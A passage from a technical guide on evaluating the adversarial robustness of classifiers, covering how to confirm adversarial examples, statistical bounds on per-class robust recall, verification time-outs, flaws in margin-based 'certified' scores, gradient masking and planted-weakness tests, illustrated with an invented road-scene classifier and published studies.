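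The true label must also still apply after the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three researchers and GPT-4 labelled 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that a very robust network had misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one researcher gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images (28 percent) were invalid. In 39 percent of these, most of the researchers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class.

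The study was small, and the raters belonged to the research team. The images were also tiny, and fooling a very robust network probably takes more visible changes. The share of invalid images could be much lower for large road photographs at 4/255. Still, the tester should ask several people to label each changed pedestrian image without telling them the expected answer, and mix in unchanged images so that they don't learn to guess "pedestrian".

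Finally, the error must recur on the software and hardware that the car will use, and so must the correct classification of the original. Tiny numerical differences can change close decisions. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) reports that merely reordering the inputs within batches changed 531 labels. An error that occurs only on the test computer does not show a fault in the deployed system.

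### What one confirmed example proves

If one adversarial example with a perturbation of size d is confirmed, the classifier is not locally robust at that input for epsilon d or any larger epsilon in the same norm. The critical epsilon is therefore below d. In the two-pixel case, the rounded example shows that the critical epsilon is below 0.047, and its exact value is 0.04.

The measured size of the change is more informative than the limit set for the attack. An image misclassified under a limit of 4/255 might have needed a change of only 2/255. The tester can often find a smaller change by shrinking the original one and checking whether the error persists, or by running an attack that minimises the size. If several attacks succeed on the same image, the smallest confirmed change gives the best upper bound on the size needed to cause an error.

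An adversarial example found under one norm also disproves local robustness under other norms, at a radius equal to the size of its perturbation in each. For example, on a 224 by 224 colour image, an error at 4/255 in L-infinity disproves local robustness in L2 at 6.1.

One adversarial example also refutes any claim to have proved robustness for that input. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) contrasts such claims with measured rates. A robust accuracy of 90 percent allows for some failures, so one more misclassified image does not contradict it. A certificate is a claim that no allowed change to a particular input alters its label, so a single counterexample proves it false.

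This has happened with a published certifier, a program that passes or rejects each input. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier while doubling those in the next. The network's true sensitivity barely changed, but a bug made the certifier greatly underestimate it. The certifier reported that 98.42 percent of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to L2 changes of up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that limit for 8,682 of the images it had passed.

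Before rejecting a proof, the tester should check that the proof and the example concern the same network, image, norm and epsilon. Some certificates apply to a modified classifier. Randomised smoothing, for instance, adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the label the network assigns most often. Its certificate covers that combined vote, so an error by the underlying network on a single image does not refute it. The certificate also holds only with a stated probability.

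### What it leaves open

One adversarial example does not show how many others surround the same image, or how likely an error is in normal driving.

Dikmen took 100 speech recordings and tested every change that moves a single count of the input signal to a neighboring 5-millisecond slot, which produced 725,070 changed inputs. Of the 84 recordings that the classifier originally got right, 13 had at least one change that caused an error. Yet average accuracy under a randomly chosen change was 0.54 percentage points above the original 84 percent, because some changes corrected existing mistakes. Five of the 84 recordings accounted for 93 percent of the harmful changes, so an example from one of them would give a very misleading picture of the other 79.

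One adversarial example also does not show that a class as a whole is weak. If an attack succeeds on one of 100 randomly chosen pedestrian images, the share of vulnerable pedestrian images could still be as low as about 0.05 percent, the 95 percent lower bound given by the method below.

### From a count of images to a class

If all 37 pedestrian examples from the invented attack pass the checks, robust recall on those 100 images is at most 63 percent. The tester needs no statistics to establish this bound, because it applies only to the images examined.

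A claim about other pedestrian images does need statistics. Let p be the share of all correctly classified pedestrian images that this attack would break. If the tester chose the 100 images independently and at random, the number broken follows a binomial distribution. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which a result of 37 or more would have only a 5 percent chance:

Σ C(100, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 37 to 100.

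C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 100. A computer can solve the equation by trying values of p:

| Assumed share p | Chance of 37 or more broken images |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 0.5% |
| 28.9% | about 5% |
| 33% | about 23% |

The lower bound is therefore about 29 percent. Bounds calculated this way are correct for at least 95 percent of random samples.

The bound also applies to the share of images that are truly vulnerable, which is at least as large as the share the attack can break because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. Robust recall among correctly classified pedestrian images is therefore at most about 71 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This bound is weaker than the 63 percent for the tested images because the attack may break a larger share of the sample than of all such images.

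A tester could calculate an upper bound on p in the same way, but that bound would apply only to this attack. A better attack might break all 100 images, so the count gives no lower bound above zero on robust recall.

Random selection is the assumption most likely to fail. A tester who picks difficult images will find a higher failure rate than the class average. In an extreme case, Jung and Szyller selected training images that seemed easy to push across a boundary, gave them wrong labels and trained a network on them. Small changes restored the true label on 91 percent of the selected images that the network had learned to mislabel, while an ordinary attack at the same epsilon succeeded on 37 percent of ordinary images. These rates measure somewhat different things, but nobody could infer the rate on ordinary images from the rate on the selected ones.

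Road images also tend to come in sequences, and consecutive frames of the same person are not independent. Suppose the 100 images were 20 scenes with five nearly identical frames each, and all five frames of a scene gave the same result. The sample would carry about as much information as 20 images. If the attack succeeded on seven of the 20 scenes, a similar share to 37 of 100, the lower bound would be about 18 percent instead of 29. Choosing one frame at random from each of 100 separately chosen scenes avoids the problem.

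If some candidates fail the checks, the tester should lower the count of broken images but keep all 100 in the total. An invalid candidate doesn't show that its image is robust, since another change might cause a genuine error. For example, if people could no longer see the pedestrian in five of the 37 changed images, the confirmed count would be 32 of 100, and the lower bound would fall to about 24 percent.

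## Building a robustness profile for each class

The 37 broken pedestrian images describe one epsilon and errors of every kind. To build a class profile that covers a range of epsilon and keeps the wrong labels apart, a tester should:

1. Draw the same number of images at random from each class, with at most one from any scene.
2. Classify the unchanged images and record the errors separately.
3. For each remaining image, find the smallest change that causes an error, or the tightest limits on its size.
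4. Plot each class's robust recall against epsilon.
5. Repeat the search for each wrong class separately, and fill in a table of true class by target class.

### Initial errors, curves and target classes

An image that the classifier gets wrong effectively has a critical epsilon of zero. In their 2024 study of MNIST digit classifiers, Bosman and colleagues left such images out of their critical epsilon distributions but noted that robust recall must include them. Their network mnist_relu_4_1024 correctly classified all 100 test images of the digit 0, but only 83 of the 100 eights. Its robust recall curve for eights therefore starts at 83 percent, however robust those 83 images are.

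Leaving out initial errors can also distort a comparison of networks. This network's robust accuracy of 93.9 percent at epsilon 0.012 must exclude them, because the network classified only 93.5 percent of the unchanged test images correctly. If the figure describes the test images, including initial errors lowers it to about 87.8 percent and lowers mnist-net's from 94.8 to 92.4 percent, so the gap between the two networks grows from 0.9 to 4.6 points.

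Once the tester knows each image's critical epsilon, they can draw the whole curve without further searching. The curve drops each time epsilon passes an image's critical value, by one percentage point if the class has 100 images. The left end matters most for safety because it shows the errors caused by the smallest changes. Two classes with the same median critical epsilon can have very different left ends.

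For the table of target classes, suppose a targeted attack on the invented road classifier gave these counts at 4/255, out of 100 images per class:

| True class | Into pedestrian | Into cyclist | Into vehicle | Into empty road | Into any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | – | 31 | 4 | 9 | 37 |
| Cyclist | 44 | – | 12 | 3 | 52 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 2 | – | 9 | 11 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

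The three target counts for pedestrians add up to 44, not 37, because the attack made the classifier assign some images to more than one wrong class. The nine pedestrian images misclassified as empty road are probably the most urgent result in this invented table, although cyclists have the highest total.

### Upper limits from attacks

Attacks give only upper bounds on critical epsilon, so a robust recall curve built from them lies on or above the true curve. The gap between the two curves can differ from class to class.

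Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, found that strengthening an attack lowered accuracy most on the classes that were already weak. When they switched from the one-step fast gradient sign method to PGD on a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 81.2 to 71.6 percent on automobiles and from 41.5 to 25.3 percent on cats. On another network, they made the softmax values more extreme by dividing the logits by a small constant during the attack. Accuracy fell from 47.9 to 23.0 percent on deer, but only from 70.5 to 66.9 percent on horses.

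A weak attack can hide much of the gap in robustness between classes, and the curve for the weakest class may overstate its robustness the most. The tester should at least repeat the test on the critical class with a stronger attack and check how much its curve changes.

### Proven limits from complete verification

A complete verifier can supply the missing lower limit. Most networks that people verify use ReLU units, which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If each unit stayed either "on" or "off" throughout the perturbation set, the network would be linear there, and the verifier could calculate the worst change directly, as in the two-pixel example.

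The verifier usually can't determine the state of every unit in the network, so it splits the problem into cases and calculates limits on the class scores in each one. If those limits rule out a wrong class scoring highest, the case is closed. Otherwise the verifier splits the case again, and it continues until it has closed every case or found an adversarial example. This method, called branch and bound, can take a very long time because each undecided unit may double the number of cases.

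One run answers the question for only one epsilon, so finding the critical epsilon takes a series of runs. Bosman and colleagues use k-binary search, which runs k queries on the same image at once. With k = 2, the queries use two values a < b, and there are three useful outcomes:

- An adversarial example at a settles b as well, so the search stops the query at b and continues below a.
- A proof of robustness at b settles a as well, so the search stops the query at a and continues above b.
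- A proof at a and an adversarial example at b leave only the values between them.

For instance, on a grid from 0.001 to 0.799 in steps of 0.002, the first pair could be 0.267 and 0.533. If the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.267, the next pair could be 0.089 and 0.177. This can be faster than ordinary binary search because query times are unpredictable, and a quick answer at one epsilon can save hours of work at the other.

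The search ends with a proof at one grid value and an adversarial example at the next one up. The lower value is a lower bound on critical epsilon and is at most one grid step too low.

### How to record time-outs

Some queries run out of time or memory before they reach an answer. The tester should then record two numbers for the image: L(x), the largest epsilon with a proof of robustness, and U(x), the smallest epsilon with an adversarial example. Among images that the classifier gets right at the start, these numbers limit the robust recall of class k from both sides:

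(number with L(x) ≥ ε) / nₖ ≤ Rₖ(ε) ≤ (number with U(x) > ε) / nₖ.

The profile then has two curves per class with a band between them. Bosman and colleagues point out in their 2025 extension that time-outs and memory errors widen the gap between the largest proven epsilon and the smallest known adversarial change. Even without these failures, the gap is at least one grid step.

Suppose a verifier proved 48 of the 100 invented pedestrian images robust at 4/255, the attack broke 37, and the other 15 timed out. Robust recall is then between 48 and 63 percent. Counting the time-outs as robust would give 63 percent, and dropping them would give 48 out of 85, or 56 percent. Reporting either figure alone would hide the 15 unresolved images. Dropping them could also bias the estimate, because they are unlikely to be typical. Queries tend to be hardest near the critical epsilon, where both proofs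 and adversarial examples are hard to find.

A low overall number of time-outs can still be a serious problem for one class. If 2 percent of about 1,000 images time out, those roughly 20 images could all belong to the same class of 100 images. The tester should therefore report time-outs for each class, along with the time limit, the memory limit and the hardware.

### Three digit classifiers, class by class

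Bosman and colleagues used this method in their 2024 study. They chose three fully connected MNIST networks from a larger group for having the highest median or minimum critical epsilon on training or test images, so the results don't describe typical networks. For each digit, they drew 100 training and 100 test images. They ran k-binary search with k = 2 on the grid with steps of 0.002, about half a grey level in an 8-bit image. Each query ran on one processor core with 20 gigabytes of memory and a one-hour limit. About 2 percent of cases ended in time-outs or memory errors.

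To compare two classes, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the greatest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. They called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. They concluded that the distributions for different digits differed significantly, but their appendix shows no significant difference on test images for about a fifth of the pairs of digits (28 of 135 across the three networks). For mnist-net, for example, the test could not distinguish the digit 2 from the digits 3, 4, 5 or 6.

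The analysis has no evident correction for multiple tests. Testing 135 pairs would produce about seven "significant" results even if all classes were equally robust. Since 107 pairs differed significantly, chance can't explain most of the differences. In most classes, training and test images had similar distributions.

One network could also be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. For the digit 6, the images that were easiest to change for one network were often not the easiest for the other. A buyer choosing between networks therefore needs each network's profile for the class that matters.

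To compare target classes, the researchers took images of the digit 9 and verified each of the nine wrong digits separately. They picked the 9 because earlier work suggested that its errors varied most between targets, so other digits may show smaller differences. Most pairs of targets differed significantly, but for mnist_relu_4_1024, the distributions for targets 0 and 2 were almost identical on test images. For mnist-net, the critical epsilons for turning a 9 into a 6 seemed to form three clusters, which the researchers could not yet explain.

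This part of the analysis covers only one digit because of the computation required. A full table for ten digits has 90 cells. With 100 images per digit, filling it would take 9,000 searches per network, compared with 1,000 for errors of any kind.

The 2025 extension covered 12 fully connected MNIST networks, then other designs and datasets. For 11 of the 12, Bosman and colleagues found that critical epsilon was compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. A tester could use this pattern to estimate critical epsilon for images that timed out. But a curve that fits the middle of the data may fit poorly at the low end, which matters most for safety. Most of the adversarially trained networks also did not follow the pattern.

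The extension also showed the method's limits. Adversarial training improved robustness but generally increased the computation needed for verification. For CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, complete verification took too much computation to produce dependable distributions. Current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. For a real road camera, a tester will probably have to combine attacks with incomplete verification, which can prove some lower limits faster but may return no answer.

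### Margin scores and the word "certified"

A much cheaper approach uses only the classifier's output for the unchanged image. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, start from the margin, the lead of the true class y over the best wrong class once the scores lie between 0 and 1. Their score for one image is

g(x) = √(π/2) · max(p_y − max pⱼ, 0),

where p_y is the true class's score, the inner maximum covers the wrong classes and √(π/2) is about 1.253. They average it over artificial images from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. In their tests this was roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

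GF-Score, by Shah and colleagues, takes the average separately for each class:

Ωₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ g(x), summed over the nₖ images of class k.

Both papers call the score "certified", meaning that g(x) is a proven lower limit on the L2 change that alters the label. A margin can provide such a limit only if there is also a limit on how fast it shrinks as the pixels change. In the two-pixel example, the pedestrian lead is 0.20 and can shrink by at most √13 (about 3.61) per unit of L2 change. Dividing 0.20 by √13 gives 0.055, the true distance to an error.

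The GREAT formula contains no such slope. For the same image, softmax gives 0.550 for pedestrian and 0.450 for empty road, so the margin is about 0.100 and g(x) is 0.125. That "certified" distance is more than twice the true distance. A generator that produced only this image would have an average score of 0.125, so the example also contradicts the theorem about averages.

The error seems to lie in where the proof adds noise. The factor √(π/2) comes from the sound result that averaging a function over Gaussian noise in its input limits how steep the averaged function can be. But in the proof by Li and colleagues, the noise is the generator's random input, so averaging over it limits the effect of changes to those random numbers, not to the pixels.

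Their published figures also conflict with the claim. After tuning, one CIFAR-10 model had an average score of 1.216 on 500 generated images. The model still classified 87.2 percent of generated images correctly when AutoAttack made L2 changes of up to 0.5. If g(x) were a valid limit, the other 12.8 percent could score at most 0.5 each, and the average could not exceed about 1.16. Li and colleagues also compared untuned scores with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack on 20 images. Every score was lower than the corresponding distance, which is consistent with a valid limit, but 20 images can't prove that the limit is valid.

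#### The effect of temperature

Tuning also causes a problem because it changes the temperature T, the number that divides the logits before softmax or a similar function. Rescaling the logits changes the score but not any label, so every critical epsilon stays the same. With T = 0.01, the two-pixel image's score rises from 0.125 to 1.253, while the true distance stays at 0.055.

Li and colleagues choose the temperature that best matches the results of an attack. Shah and colleagues avoid running attacks and choose the temperature at which the ranking of models best matches their ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they chose 2.70, which lowered one model's score from 0.526 to 0.330 and raised another's from 0.086 to 0.235. The scores changed even though the classifiers' decisions did not, so they are not proven distances.

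They report that tuning raised the rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.662 to 0.871. The untuned scores in their appendix give 0.662, but the tuned scores give only about 0.52. Tuning moves one model from eleventh place to fourth, although RobustBench ranks it second from last among the 17.

#### Averages and measures of disparity

Even if the limit for each image is valid, the class average is not a safe limit for the weakest images. If 63 of the 100 invented pedestrian images had a critical epsilon of 8/255 and the other 37 had 1/255, the average would be about 5.4/255, but changes of 4/255 could still make the classifier misclassify those 37.

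GF-Score summarises the differences between classes in four ways:

- The Robustness Disparity Index is the highest class score minus the lowest.
- The normalised Gini coefficient is the average difference between pairs of class scores, divided by twice the mean score. It is zero if all classes are equal.
- Worst-case class robustness is the lowest class score.
- The fairness-penalised score is the mean class score minus λ times the disparity index. Shah and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

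They applied these measures to 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models. Cat had the lowest score in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models, and dog in the other four. Automobile had the highest score in ten. The disparity index tended to rise with the overall score, which they present as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness.

That conclusion depends on the measure. The gap between classes can't be large if every score is small. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap, 0.11, had a best class score of only 0.158. The Gini coefficient, which adjusts for the size of the scores, mostly falls as the overall score rises. Among the five ImageNet models, it is 0.454 for the model with the lowest overall score and 0.299 for the model with the highest.

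Margin scores may still help a tester decide which images to attack or verify first, but the tester should not use them to draw the lower curve of a class profile.

### How large the measured gaps are

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that classes differed in robustness even when each had the same number of training images, and that adversarial training tended to widen the differences. In 2021, Tian and colleagues measured these gaps on six datasets. The largest gap between classes was about 6 percentage points on MNIST, 40 to 50 on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, and up to 80 on ImageNet.

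More recent training methods have narrowed the gap without closing it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, compared methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network design, ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, the results included:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
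|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| RSLAD, in which a small network learns from a robust larger one | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| WAT, which focuses on the worst class | 45.97% | 29.50% |
| ABSLD, the researchers' own method | 50.25% | 31.00% |

With standard adversarial training, accuracy on the worst class is little more than a third of the average. WAT's average is slightly lower than that of standard adversarial training, but its worst-class accuracy is 12.7 points higher. RSLAD has the best average in the comparison, but three other methods beat its worst-class accuracy by more than three points. These figures come from attacks, so they are upper limits on true robust accuracy.

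A network without adversarial training scored zero in every class at this epsilon, so it had no gap between classes. A small gap is therefore good only if the worst class also scores well.

### Which classes attract errors

A class can be robust itself and still be a dangerous wrong answer for other classes. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measure this with the Class False Positive Score:

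CFPS(j) = (images of other classes that receive label j) / (all misclassified images).

Medi and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 on several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Deer had the fewest correct classifications, but images from other classes were most often misclassified as cat. A targeted attack on one network at 2/255 also succeeded more often when the target was cat than when it was deer. They suggest that cat images vary so much that the network assigns the cat label to a complicated region, which is easy to reach from almost anywhere. They did not test this explanation.

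Suppose the invented road classifier labelled 42 of the 100 broken images as pedestrian, 30 as cyclist, 11 as vehicle and 17 as empty road. Empty road then has a score of 0.17, although the attack broke none of the images that actually show an empty road. Anyone who looked only at robust recall would call empty road the safest class and could miss that it is also the most dangerous wrong label.

Because the score is a share rather than a count, a classifier with ten broken images could have the same scores as one with 1,000. The score also combines all the true classes. The table of true class by target class avoids both problems, and a tester can use it to work out most of what the score would add.

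Readers should also check what a paper means by class accuracy. Medi and colleagues' formula for cat accuracy counts an image of another class as correct if the network labels it anything but "cat", even if that label is wrong. With ten equally common classes, a network that never predicted "cat" would have 90 percent accuracy for cats but zero recall.

### Picking the worst of many classes

The lowest score among many classes usually underestimates that class's true robust recall, because the class that scores lowest often has both low true recall and a sample that happened to be unusually hard. Suppose every class had a true robust recall of 60 percent and the tester drew 100 images from each. Chance alone would bring the lowest score down to about 52 percent on average among ten classes, and about 48 percent among 100. With 1,000 classes and 50 images each, chance would bring it down to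 about 37 percent.

CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so Zhao and colleagues reported the average of the worst tenth of the classes instead of the single worst one. This figure is steadier but still biased. In the example with 100 equal classes, the worst ten would average about 51 or 52 percent.

GF-Score's weakest classes are uncertain for the same reason. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of 0.069 that holds for all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once. In seven of their 17 models, the weakest class's score is smaller than that margin. With the 50 images per class in ImageNet's standard test set, the formula gives a margin of about 0.41.

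A tester who wants to name the worst class should use one sample to find it and fresh images to measure it. If the tester instead chooses a class in advance because its errors do the most harm, such as pedestrian, that choice doesn't require a second sample.

### Do the gaps come from the data or the training?

The same classes tend to be weak across different models, which suggests that the data is responsible. Benz and colleagues measured how far each class's ordinary accuracy was above or below the average, then compared this pattern between networks. On CIFAR-10, the patterns had a cosine similarity above 0.93 (1 would mean identical patterns), and changing the optimiser or learning-rate schedule made little difference. They suspect that a class is weak when another class has very similar features, as with cats and dogs. Tian and colleagues found that cat was the weakest class and automobile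 the most robust under every combination of attack and defence they tried.

Tian and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of cat pictures with plain white, which raised accuracy under attack from 26.2 to 40.3 percent without retraining. They then retrained the network without any dogs in the training set. Of 200 cat images that the attack had made the original network classify as dogs, 119 became robust.

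Shah and colleagues likewise attribute the cat class's low robustness to the data, because it appears across many training methods. But all 17 of their CIFAR-10 models were built to resist attacks, often with closely related methods, so the weakness could also come from what their training has in common.

Direct changes to training do affect the gaps between classes. Zhao and colleagues varied the soft labels, which spread some of the target probability over the wrong classes. Using the same images in both runs, they first spread 0.2 for every class, then 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. Under PGD, accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2 to 30.2 percent and from 30.9 to 39.1 percent, while the average barely changed.

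Improving robustness for one class can reduce it for another. When Tian and colleagues reduced the weight of the robustness term for dogs during training, accuracy under attack rose from 26.2 to 33.6 percent for cats and fell from 43.0 to 34.1 percent for dogs.

The data probably largely determine which classes are hard, and training strongly influences how large the gaps become. The MNIST profiles fit this too, since networks trained on the same digits had different strengths. A tester can use earlier results to guess which classes need the most images, but should measure the profile again after every retraining. If developers have tried to improve results for the pedestrian class, the tester should check the cyclist curve especially carefully.

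## What it means when an attack finds nothing

The attack on the invented road classifier broke none of the 100 empty-road images at 4/255. This shows only that this attack, with these settings, found no adversarial examples for these images. The result would be the same if every image had an adversarial example and the attack missed them all.

The class's first place in the profile is just as provisional. Mu and Lim warn that accuracy under attack depends on the attack, so a ranking based on that accuracy may differ from the true ranking. The risk is greater with adversarial training, because developers may have trained the network against the same kind of attack they later use to test it.

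### Why 10,000 steps are not 10,000 samples

With random sampling, we can calculate the chance of missing errors that exist. If 1 in 1,000 of the perturbations around an image causes an error, the chance that 10,000 independent draws all miss is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The calculation works because every draw has the same chance of causing an error, whatever the earlier draws found.

PGD computes each step from the image that the previous step produced, so 10,000 steps follow one path through the perturbation set. Once the path reaches a local peak of the loss, the remaining steps stay near it. If the attack has no random component, running it again repeats the path and adds no information.

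Random restarts are independent samples of starting points, not of perturbations. A thousand failed restarts show that few starting points lead this attack to an error, but an error could still exist where the attack almost never reaches.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to make an error at one chosen point near each of ten inputs and to resist attacks elsewhere. They then attacked each input with AutoAttack and with PGD, using up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted errors. The errors lay in very thin regions. On two networks that the researchers measured, a further L-infinity change of less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the correct label, compared with an epsilon of 0.5 for one network and 0.2 for the other.

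These are extreme cases. The inputs were random lists of 10 to 75 numbers, and the networks were deliberately trained to hide the errors. The survival rate therefore doesn't indicate how often attacks miss errors in ordinary networks. But the result shows that no general rule can convert a number of failed steps into a probability of robustness.

A failed attack can still be much better evidence of robustness than a failed random search. In the invented test, the attack caused errors on 100 images, and the random perturbations caused none on those same images.

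### Gradient masking

A common reason for a failed attack is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give little useful information about how to cause an error. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that a defence can appear strong because it conceals gradients, while the underlying weakness remains. Masking can be deliberate or accidental. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the apparent protection often fails against attacks that don't need the network's gradients.

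For example, multiplying both of the two-pixel classifier's scores by 1,000 changes no label and no critical epsilon, but it raises the pedestrian lead on the original image from 0.20 to 200. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then contains the factor 1/(1 + e²⁰⁰), which is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so if PGD starts from the original image, it never moves, however many steps the tester allows.

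Masking can also affect one class more than others. If the road classifier gave very high scores to empty road and moderate scores to everything else, gradients could vanish on the empty-road images alone. The attack's success on pedestrians and cyclists would then be weak evidence that it works on empty road. A count of zero for that class could result from either masking or real robustness.

Errors in the test software have a similar effect. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes defences that clean each image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) before classifying it. Standard software computed the wrong gradients through this step. According to the review, no single procedure yet handles masking across fixed, randomised, multimodal and agent systems. A road classifier with no random component is one of the easier cases.

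### Signs of a weak search

Three results should make a tester suspicious.

- **The attack still fails at a huge epsilon.** At an L-infinity epsilon of 1, the perturbation set contains every possible image, including correctly classified pedestrians. A working attack should therefore change the label of all 100 empty-road images. These changed images wouldn't count as adversarial examples, since their true labels may change too, but they test whether the attack works.
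- **A search that doesn't use the network's gradients beats one that does.** The gradients should normally help, so this suggests that they are misleading or missing.
- **More restarts keep finding new examples.** If the count is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would probably raise it further.

The rescaled two-pixel classifier shows all three signs. PGD started from the original image fails even at an epsilon of 1. Trying the four corners of the perturbation set at epsilon 0.05 finds the error at once. Fewer than one in five random starting points in that set have a gradient that 32-bit arithmetic can store, so PGD with random starts may need several restarts to succeed.

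*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied the second check to classifiers that compare each input with training examples. It compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the classifier's outputs at slightly different inputs. PGD was stronger for every type of classifier except one, and the paper concluded that only this type masked its gradients. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the same problem can make both methods fail. On the rescaled two-pixel classifier, the loss rounds to zero at every point near the original image, so SPSA would also estimate a gradient of zero. A query-only search should therefore compare the raw scores.

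In *Fluently Lying* (2026), attacks built on a different network had almost no effect on an object detector, while attacks that used the detector's own gradients had a strong effect. Masking would produce the opposite pattern.

A search can be weak even when there are no warning signs. Both 1,000 restarts and AutoAttack, which includes the query-only Square Attack, failed to find the 206 errors that Zhou and colleagues planted, so neither check would have raised suspicion.

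### A search compared with the full answer

Testers rarely know what an attack has missed, but in the October 2026 speech audit, Dikmen tried every allowed change and so established that exactly 13 of the 84 initially correct recordings were vulnerable.

Dikmen then worked out how many of the 13 a limited search would have found. The main strategies were:

- Random: try the same number of random changes on each of the 84 recordings.
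- Margin-guided: spend the whole budget on random changes to the 21 recordings where the top class had the smallest lead.
- Gradient-guided: use one gradient per recording to rank its possible changes by how much they should help the second-placed class, then try them in that order.

| Changes tried in total | Found by random search (average) | Found by margin-guided search (average) | Found by gradient-guided search |
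|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 3.71 of 13 | 6.03 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| 8,400 | 7.61 of 13 | 9.42 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| 84,000 | 10.30 of 13 | 11.05 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

The searches missed different recordings. Recording 1627 had only one harmful change among 6,941. Its lead was the 44th smallest of the 84, so the margin-guided search did not try it at any budget. With 10, 100 or 1,000 tries on this recording, random search has about a 0.14, 1.4 or 14 percent chance of finding the harmful change. The gradient ranking placed that change 781st, so the gradient-guided search found it only at the largest budget.

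The gradient-guided search missed the harmful changes to recordings 9282 and 1534, which ranked 4,509th and 5,612th, at every budget. But the margin-guided search concentrated on 21 recordings that included both, and its largest budget allows 4,000 tries per recording. A tester would probably do better to split a fixed budget between different kinds of search than to use it all on one.

Using the gradients for all 34 wrong classes helped little. The better of two such rankings found 4, 8 and 11 recordings. Finding all 13 with the original ranking took 461,380 tries, or 73 percent of all possible changes to the 84 recordings.

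These gradient searches were much weaker than PGD because they ranked single changes once and never updated the ranking. The network's units also switch abruptly between firing and not firing, so Dikmen had to replace their true gradients with smooth approximations. The audit therefore doesn't show that a modern iterative attack would miss the same recordings. Dikmen also chose the margin-guided strategy after seeing the audit's results, and 13 vulnerable recordings are too few to rank the methods in general.

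#### Batch order and hardware

A search result also depends on how the software runs the network. The batch reordering changed 531 of Dikmen's 9,981 validation labels but lowered accuracy only from 86.33 to 85.86 percent. The labels changed because the code mixed values from different recordings at two stages of the network. Keeping the recordings separate at those stages made every score identical in both orders.

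The main audit avoided this fault by running one recording at a time. In its ordinary batch mode, the classifier misclassified two of the 13 vulnerable recordings before any change, so an audit in that mode would have started from a different list.

The choice of processor mattered much less. Dikmen reran all 25,820 label-altering changes on both a CPU and a GPU. The GPU reproduced every label and the CPU all but 26, and both runs confirmed the same 13 vulnerable recordings. But Dikmen did not rerun the 699,250 changes that had not altered a label, so the check could not reveal recordings vulnerable only on the CPU. A tester of the road classifier should therefore match the car's batch size as well as its software and hardware.

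### Planting weaknesses to measure a search

Trying every change is impossible for a road image. A tester can instead plant adversarial examples and count how many the attack finds. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each image:

1. Draw random points well inside the norm ball around the image, and at least one point on its edge.
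2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the edge points another.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly, and skip the image if it does not. Each edge point is now a guaranteed adversarial example for the modified network.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, and compare it with a random search that makes about as many tries.

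Because most of the network stays the same, a feature that blocks the attack will usually block it in the test too. The researchers also scale the new scores to the original range, since very large or small scores can make a weak attack fail.

One test of an attack plants adversarial examples and requires the attack to find them for at least 95 percent of images. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. The attack used to evaluate one defence found the planted examples for only 4 percent of images because some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. Correcting this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the rate to 100 percent. The corrected attack then reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the published 60.15 percent to at most 1 percent.

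Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation. One flawed evaluation passed because its attack worked properly, but it aimed away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't reveal this fault because the modified network starts with no mistakes. Another flawed evaluation passed because its planted examples were too easy to find, and random search found them for more than 75 percent of images. Four improved attacks failed the test but still broke the real defences, so a low score doesn't mean that an attack is useless.

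#### Training-time canaries

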